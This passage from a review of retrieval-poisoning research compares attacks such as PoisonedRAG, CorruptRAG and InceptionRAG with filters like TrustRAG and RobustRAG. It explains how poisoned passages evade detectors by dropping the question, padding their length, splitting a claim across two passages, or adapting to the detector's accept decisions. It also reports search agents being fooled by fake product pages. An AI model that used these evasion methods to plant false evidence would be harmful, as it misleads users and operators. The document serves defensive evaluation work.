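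Siu and colleagues' other example shows that the exception is too broad. The user asks the agent to order ingredients, and the recipe page contains the text "use payment method ending in 9876". They say the agent commits a violation if it follows this text, because only the user may choose the card. But they also say that paying with that card serves the shopping task, which makes H equal to 1, so their formula allows the payment. A stricter rule would have to specify what the agent may take from each source, so that it could use a recipe's oven temperature but not its choice of card.

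Memory makes such rules harder to enforce. In another of their examples, an agent stores a claim from a malicious document that Alice has temporary administrator privileges, and later gives her access to a database. The agent should have checked the list of permissions, which a memory should not override.

Siu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably supply the information the framework requires. Finding which input caused an action is again a matter of measuring influence, which is an unsolved problem, as is tracing information through a neural network to its source. In the meantime, an operator can require the user's approval for payments and permission changes, whatever the apparent source of the instruction.

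### False identities, earned trust and stolen accounts

An attacker who can't become a trusted source may pretend to be several ordinary ones, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Suppose a system weights votes by estimated reliability and starts every newcomer at 50%. Six new identities then outweigh three established sources rated at 90%, by 3 to 2.7. Signatures don't prevent this, because one person can create six pairs of keys.

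A search for copied text can miss planted passages that are worded differently from one another. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, gave Qwen2.5-72B ten passages per question: six planted ones supporting a false answer, two supporting the correct answer and two fillers. The model gave the attacker's answer to 4.0% of 500 questions when the planted passages were near-copies, and to 22.8% when their wording varied. A filter that compared words caught every group of near-copies but none of the varied groups. A filter based on embeddings caught 98.6% of the varied groups, but it also flagged 12.1% of pairs of legitimate passages on the same topic.

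The passages had no source labels, so the experiment didn't test a defence based on provenance. It showed that a system can't infer independence from differences in wording. The usual defence is to make identities harder to obtain, for example by verifying organisations before they can contribute, or to limit the combined weight of all new sources. Either measure makes an attack harder, but a company with many real subsidiaries might still pass as several independent sources.

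An attacker can instead submit accurate entries to earn trust, then submit false ones. Under the simple Beta(1,1) method, a source that has been right 100 times has an estimate of 99%. After 30 false entries, its estimate is still 101/132, or about 77%, slightly higher than that of the honest source with ten checked answers.

SuperLocalMemory's test included an agent that behaved well for 100 operations and then began writing entries that contradicted the memory. Its trust score fell from 0.902 to 0.249, low enough to block it. Equal weights for good and bad operations would have left the score at about 0.50, so the system must have counted bad behaviour more heavily. Giving recent behaviour more weight would also block such an agent sooner. Both weightings make honest sources lose trust faster after an ordinary mistake, and neither helps if the attacker needs only one false entry, such as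 a new bank account.

Someone who steals a reputable source's account inherits its reputation immediately, and with the secret key can produce valid signatures. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that RA-RAG would not detect a hacked account until its next update. A quicker response is to watch for sudden changes in what a source publishes and hold consequential claims until a separate channel confirms them.

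### New sources and honest mistakes

Protection against false identities works by distrusting newcomers, so it also penalises honest ones. In Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's scheme, a careful article from an unknown source has a λ of 0.35, less than the 0.40 given to a user's post. If nobody retrieves the article, nobody checks it, and its score never improves. Rank-weighted sampling has the same effect when a page ranks low because it is new.

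Scores based on agreement particularly penalise a source that is right before the others, because RA-RAG would count the first correct report of a change as an error. Hwang and colleagues also concede that specialised topics have too few sources to compare. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for whole corpora, in which a curated corpus lets a service trust its sources but can't cover every question.

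An operator can reduce the harm by treating low trust as a reason to check an entry rather than delete it. The system could reserve one retrieval slot for an unfamiliar source, tell the user that its claim is unconfirmed, and refuse to act irreversibly on it. It could also estimate each source's reliability separately by topic, so that the parish website counts for little on medicine but a great deal on its own village hall. However, this requires more checked answers, and small sources have the fewest.

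A trusted source can make honest mistakes. If a source is 95% reliable, about one in 20 of its answers is false, but that figure doesn't identify which one. A table with a misplaced decimal point can carry a valid signature from a statistics office that has an excellent record and the authority to report the figure. Comparing the table with earlier years might expose the error. Once the office issues a correction, provenance lets the operator find every entry that used the table, including an agent's own notes if they recorded where the number came from.

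## What counts as protection: how defences are measured

A system that answers every question with "I don't know" never gives the attacker's answer, but it never gives the right one either. Judging a defence therefore takes at least four measures:

- the attack success rate, which is the share of targeted questions that get the attacker's answer;
- accuracy under attack, the share of those same questions that get the correct answer;
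- accuracy on clean questions, which nobody has attacked;
- for a detector, the false-positive rate at the threshold the operator will actually use.

The first two don't have to add up to 100%, because a system can give a third answer or none. The third shows what the defence costs when nothing is wrong. If a defence raises accuracy under attack by g points and lowers clean accuracy by c points, it improves overall accuracy only when the share of attacked questions is above

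c / (c + g)

For the attention-variance filter, that share was about half with GPT-4o and a tenth with Llama 3.1.

### When poison is rare

The false-positive rate matters most when there is little poison to find. If a share r of entries is poisoned, and a detector catches a share d of the poison and wrongly flags a share f of the clean entries, the share of its alarms that are right is

r·d / (r·d + (1 − r)·f)

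Suppose one entry in 10,000 is poisoned, and a detector catches 90% of poisoned entries but wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. In a corpus of a million entries, it catches 90 of the 100 poisoned entries and flags 49,995 clean ones, so only about 0.2% of the entries it flags are poisoned. In a test set where half the entries are poisoned, about 95% of the entries flagged by the same detector would be poisoned.

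At the lower rate, half of the alarms would be right only if the detector wrongly flagged no more than about one clean entry in 11,000. Showing this would take a test on some 33,000 clean entries with no false alarms, far more than most studies use to set their thresholds. If the detector deletes entries automatically, nobody has to review false alarms, but the corpus still loses 5% of its clean entries.

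### Poison that contains the question

In their October preprint *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) examined how researchers had tested 21 published defences and benchmarks. They found no false-positive rate at the threshold in use for 12 of them. That count depends a little on judgment, because their table has a plain "no" for ten evaluations and lists three more as partial, nominal or not applicable.

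They also examined the poisoned passages used in the 21 evaluations. PoisonedRAG's published code puts the target question, word for word, at the front of every planted passage, which helps the retriever find it. At least eight of the evaluations used poison of this kind. A detector can do well on such a test by detecting only the question.

Another five evaluations had a different giveaway. In one, every clean passage was 100 words long and the poisoned ones had 119 to 162 words, so counting words separated them almost perfectly. The tests of RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG and the attention-variance filter used poison that repeated the same text two to ten times. Two evaluations had neither giveaway, and six had too little published information to tell.

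Kumar and Sahaym took the poisoned passages released with PoisonedRAG for Natural Questions and deleted the question from the front of each, changing nothing else. The retriever still returned 93% of them for their target questions. The table gives the share of poisoned passages that each detector missed and the share of clean entries it wrongly removed.

| Detector | Missed, question included | Missed, question deleted | Clean removed, question included | Clean removed, question deleted |
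|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0.0% | 7.0% | 14.9% | 15.3% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 17.2% | 2.5% | 11.7% |
| A check for the question's words | 0.0% | 88.2% | 2.5% | 2.3% |

This RAGuard is a filter by Cheng and colleagues that checks how predictable a passage's wording is and how closely the passage matches the question. It shares only its name with the RAGuard that contains ZKIP. On the original poison, the simple check for the question's words did better than this RAGuard on both measures.

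TrustRAG and RAGDefender held up better because they look for groups of similar passages, and PoisonedRAG's five passages per question remain similar even without the question. This result also depends on the test's design. When Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's released code on the top five passages, all five were poisoned for 86 of 100 questions. The filter removed all five passages for 84 questions, which kept out the attacker's answer but left the generator with no passages to use.

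These results need some caution. Kumar and Sahaym wrote their own versions of seven published defences, including RAGuard. They also ran released code, but only for TrustRAG and RAGDefender. An earlier draft reported that one detector wrongly blocked 94.5% of clean medical documents, but the fault was in their version of it, and the corrected figure is 3.5%. Their corpora held 21,000 to 33,530 documents, and each figure in the table rests on 40 questions. A search of millions of documents would retrieve fewer passages that lack the question's words. The comparison before and after deletion is still good evidence because nothing else changed.

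### Good ranking, failed threshold

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned entry gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on any threshold, so it can be high even when the detector catches nothing at the threshold in use.

Suppose clean entries score between 0.1 and 0.2, poisoned ones score between 0.8 and 0.9, and the detector flags anything above 0.5. It makes no mistakes. Then an attacker rewrites the poisoned entries so that they score between 0.3 and 0.4. Every poisoned entry still ranks above every clean one, so AUROC is still 1, but the detector now misses all the poison.

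Something similar happened to a detector that Kumar and Sahaym trained. The poison in their medical corpus was much shorter than the clean abstracts, so the detector learned to treat short documents as suspicious. Kumar and Sahaym then padded the poison to normal length with shuffled words from clean text, which added no content. AUROC fell only from 1.000 to 0.953, but the share of poison missed rose from zero to 98.6%.

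A lower threshold would have recovered part of the loss. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean entries, the detector would have missed 32.1% of the padded poison. An operator can find such a threshold from clean entries alone, although 5% is a high false-positive rate when poison is rare. When the researchers removed the question and matched the length as well, AUROC fell to 0.503, which is so close to chance that no threshold could help.

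RAGuard did worse on both measures without the question, and its AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758. When a report gives only AUROC, readers cannot tell whether a detector works at its current threshold or needs a new one. A detector that blocks nearly everything can look effective if the report gives only the miss rate.

### Answers prevented and answers introduced

Attack success rates can also hide changes that cancel out. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, another October preprint, recorded four answers to each question, from the clean corpus and from the poisoned one, with and without the defence. The question, the attacker's answer and the model stayed the same throughout. If P is the share of poisoned questions on which the defence removes the attacker's answer and J the share on which it introduces that answer, the net reduction is

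N = P − J

The main model was Llama-3-8B, and the attack was PoisonedRAG with one or five planted passages per question. On 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted passage each, an adapted version of TrustRAG prevented the attacker's answer on 20 questions and introduced it on 20 others, so the attack success rate stayed at 60%.

That count used string matching, the same lenient scoring as in the main PoisonedRAG test, so any mention of the attacker's answer counted as a successful attack. Dahal and Xiong then read all 40 pairs of answers. They confirmed 16 of the 20 preventions but only 6 of the 20 introductions. In the other 14 introductions, the defended system had mentioned the false answer to question or reject it. The usual score therefore understated TrustRAG's benefit, although TrustRAG also caused a few real failures.

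The scoring method changed which defence looked better. On Natural Questions with one planted passage, string matching counted 46 successful attacks against TrustRAG and 42 against an adapted version of RobustRAG. When GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer endorsed the false claim, it counted 7 against TrustRAG and 20 against the adapted RobustRAG. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human readers on 64 of the 69 answers where it gave a definite verdict on endorsement, but it was often uncertain.

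The uncertainty is worst for clean accuracy. The judge couldn't classify TrustRAG's answer as correct or incorrect for 147 of 200 clean HotpotQA questions and 139 of 200 from Natural Questions. So the experiment shows that TrustRAG made the model endorse fewer falsehoods, but not whether the model remained useful.

Dahal and Xiong also tested detectors that make the system abstain when the retrieval scores of the top five passages form an unusual pattern. They set the thresholds to flag about 1% of clean questions. On HotpotQA, a detector based on the gap between scores caught 59 of 60 successful attacks that used one planted passage, but none of 96 that used five. With Mistral-7B as the model, the same detector caught 78 of 80 attacks with one planted passage and none of 100 with five. A paper that tested only one planted passage would therefore have reported near-perfect detection. A single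 planted passage tends to score well above its neighbours, whereas five similar ones fill the top five and leave no gap among them.

### Thirteen attacks against seven defences

A shared benchmark makes defences easier to compare because every defence faces the same questions and attacks. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 attacks and seven defences in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, usually with GPT-4o-mini as the generator. The table shows three of the attacks on Natural Questions. The refusal attack is meant to make the system answer "I don't know".

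| Defence | PoisonedRAG: accuracy | PoisonedRAG: attack success | CorruptRAG: accuracy | CorruptRAG: attack success | Refusal attack: accuracy | Refusal attack: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 62% | 4% | 88% | 13% | 87% |
| Perplexity filter | 27% | 60% | 4% | 89% | 12% | 88% |
| InstructRAG | 39% | 57% | 37% | 62% | 78% | 0% |
| AstuteRAG | 39% | 58% | 23% | 69% | 73% | 1% |
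| RobustRAG | 43% | 31% | 46% | 26% | 78% | 11% |
| TrustRAG | 68% | 5% | 70% | 4% | 74% | 1% |

InstructRAG and AstuteRAG, which change how the model reasons about retrieved texts, nearly eliminated refusals but did much less against false answers. The perplexity filter had almost no effect, as expected against fluent text. RobustRAG halved PoisonedRAG's success, but 26% of its answers were neither correct nor the ones the attacker wanted.

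TrustRAG did best by far. Zhang and colleagues still conclude that no current defence is robust, which seems too harsh given these figures but more plausible given how the poison was built. Each poisoned text included the target question, and several similar texts were planted together. CorruptRAG was designed to work with one text, but the benchmark must have planted several, because the paper reports a retrieval F1 score of 0.95 and one planted text among five retrieved could reach at most 0.33. Planting several texts suits a filter that looks for groups, so TrustRAG's 4% is weak evidence of how it would handle a single CorruptRAG entry.

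The strength of the attack also depended on the researchers' budget. PoisonedRAG uses a language model to write its false passages, and Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini because it cost about $10 per question set, compared with $96 for GPT-4.1. When GPT-4.1 wrote the passages, attack success against the same generator rose from 62% to 84%, so a defence tested against the cheaper passages faces a weaker attack.

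The benchmark's most encouraging result came from adding correct texts to the corpus, not from any of the seven defences. For most questions, the system originally retrieved only one text with the correct answer. Adding five correct texts per question cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62% to 11%, and adding 30 cut it to 3%. CorruptRAG's success rate stayed higher, falling from 88% to 50% and then to 20%. Having plenty of good evidence therefore helps, but an operator can't easily copy this method, because the researchers knew which questions the attacker had chosen and the right answers. They also put the question at the front of each correct text, so a detector that relies on the question's words would flag those texts along with the poisoned ones.

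### Attacks designed for the defence

Each of these attack success rates describes a particular attack, and a different attack may do better, so the rate is a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. Adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence being tested, give a more realistic limit. GuardRAG and the attention-variance filter both let more poison through when researchers adapted their attacks.

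Kumar and Sahaym attacked their own detector in this way. The attacker got 3.0% of poisoned documents past it before adapting and 97.7% after. The attacker needed only to learn whether the detector had accepted each trial document, with up to 500 trials per document, and didn't need access to the detector's internals. Few public systems would knowingly reveal those decisions, but an attacker could infer some of them from the system's answers.

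A defence may survive an adaptive attack only because the attack was weak. Kumar and Sahaym also ran the adapted documents against other detectors, but those documents were tuned to a different target, so the results don't show how the other detectors would perform against attacks tailored to them. Only a proof, such as RobustRAG's certificate, covers attacks that nobody has tried, and only within its stated limits.

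*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) challenges an assumption shared by many detectors, that at least one poisoned passage will look wrong on its own. It divides a false claim between two passages, neither of which states it, and the generator reaches the false conclusion by combining them. The experiment planted two passages among the ten retrieved and used Gemini 2.0 Flash as the generator. The table gives attack success rates.

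| Filter | PoisonedRAG, Natural Questions | InceptionRAG, Natural Questions | InceptionRAG, HotpotQA | InceptionRAG, MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 88.0% | 90.3% | 83.3% |
| Attention-variance filter | 16.7% | 72.3% | 75.3% | 60.0% |
| FilterRAG | 3.4% | 40.6% | 15.3% | 57.0% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 20.1% | 56.5% | 78.6% | 76.0% |
| RAGForensics | 9.2% | 48.0% | 51.0% | 54.0% |
| RAGDefender | 1.0% | 28.9% | 24.4% | 42.3% |

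Every filter reduced the attack's success, some far more than others, but none stopped it. ReliabilityRAG probably struggled because it lets the generator read the chosen passages together, which is when these two cause harm. The comparison with PoisonedRAG exaggerates the advantage of splitting the claim, since InceptionRAG could also query the system up to 25 times per question and adjust its text. Without that adjustment, its success on Natural Questions fell from 88.0% to 50.0%.

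The paper also gives a "bypass rate", the share of successful attacks that still work with the filter on. For the attention-variance filter on Natural Questions, it is 90.4%. But if attacks succeed 88.0% of the time without the filter and 72.3% with it, that share can't be higher than about 82%, so the plain success rates are safer to use.

Zhang and colleagues argue that models with stronger reasoning are more vulnerable because they are better at connecting the passages. On Natural Questions, Llama-2-7B gave the attacker's answer 46.0% of the time, but GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old model without special training in reasoning, gave it 80.3% of the time, close to the 83.6% for the reasoning version of Grok 4 Fast. The evidence fits a gap between very small models and the rest better than a steady rise with reasoning ability. As a remedy, they propose answering from each passage separately and taking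 a vote. This is the principle behind RobustRAG, which they did not include among the five filters they tested.

### Search agents and the models of 2026

Agents that search the web can look for more evidence when something seems doubtful, so results from tests with a fixed list of five passages may not apply to them. They also read pages that anyone can publish. In March 2026, investigators for a televised consumer report invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake reviews of it online. Several chatbots then recommended it.

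Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of this kind of manipulation in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*. They gave ten models 120 shopping questions and a collection of 72,039 real web pages, to which they added 770 pages promoting invented brands. The false claims were either bare assertions, claims worked into ordinary-looking guides or reviews, or claims with apparent support such as ratings and certificates. The fooled rate is the share of cases in which an agent that saw the fake brand then presented it favourably. They also tested each agent with a prompt warning it about unreliable evidence.

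| Model | Bare claim | Bare claim, warned | Claim in a guide | Claim in a guide, warned | Apparent support | Apparent support, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 17.2% | 38.6% | 19.6% | 51.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 33.3% | 47.6% | 49.2% | 46.8% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 10.9% | 32.3% | 24.2% | 35.9% | 18.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59.4% | 54.7% | 63.8% | 51.7% | 65.1% | 46.8% |

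Newer models can still be fooled. The warning lowered the fooled rate in 28 of the 30 combinations of model and type of claim, though it hardly helped GPT-5.6 Sol. In Dahal and Xiong's earlier test of Llama-3-8B on HotpotQA, a similar warning instead raised endorsement of the false answer from 35% to 61%. Larger and newer models may be better at acting on such warnings, but the tasks also differed.

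The test is hard in that no honest page contradicts the claim that an invented brand exists, so an agent has to notice that independent support is missing. The scoring is also strict, because even a mild phrase like "worth considering" counts as being fooled. The rates cover only cases where the agent saw the fake brand. The published percentages suggest that this was about half of the 120 questions, so the error rate across all questions would be roughly half as large.

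Bi and colleagues also recorded how often agents sought out and read independent evidence about the fake brand. Agents did so in about 2% of cases without a warning and about 17% with one, and the warned rate was nearly the same for all three types of claim. Despite this extra checking, warned agents still endorsed the brand in 28.6% of cases for bare claims and 38.6% for claims with apparent support. Bi and colleagues suggest that agents often fail to change their minds after checking, but only 23 warned cases showed an agent accepting the brand and then checking it, which is too few to say how often agents fail to change their minds.

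The warning raised token use by 24.5% on average and by 52.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. It also made all ten models' answers under attack slightly less useful, as judged by GPT-5.5. Letting models reason before answering helped both of the models that Bi and colleagues tested this way. Without a warning, reasoning lowered the fooled rate from 47.8% to 38.1% for Kimi K3 and from 50.3% to 34.2% for Qwen3.8-27B. In *The Facade of Truth*, by contrast, reasoning made one model more receptive to false claims.

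Whether an agent retrieves poisoned content can matter as much as how it responds to it. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) describes an attack on Co-STORM, a system that writes reports from web searches. The poisoned page appeared in the search results for 60.6% of queries, and the system mentioned the planted content for 30.7%, or about half of the queries that returned the page. The survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that agents that cross-check their sources often dilute the effect of a single planted page, but that an attacker who can place one entry in the results of every search does much better. It also cites the SafeSearch test, in which one unreliable website among real results misled the most vulnerable system in 90.5% of cases.

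The main defence in Bi and colleagues' test was a paragraph of advice. None of these search-agent results measures how much protection a filter like TrustRAG or a vote like RobustRAG's would add to a 2026 model.

A low fooled rate can also come from rejecting too much. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) tested whether models would recommend invented add-ons for AI agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none of 18, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 and GPT-5.5 accepted 16. But when the researchers supplied only genuine search results and asked about ten tasks involving the agent OpenClaw, Claude gave no useful answer to any of them, and in eight it denied that OpenClaw or its add-ons existed. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten sensibly. Claude's false rejections seemed to be specific to OpenClaw, since it made none in three questions about Hermes or in eight about ordinary developer tools.
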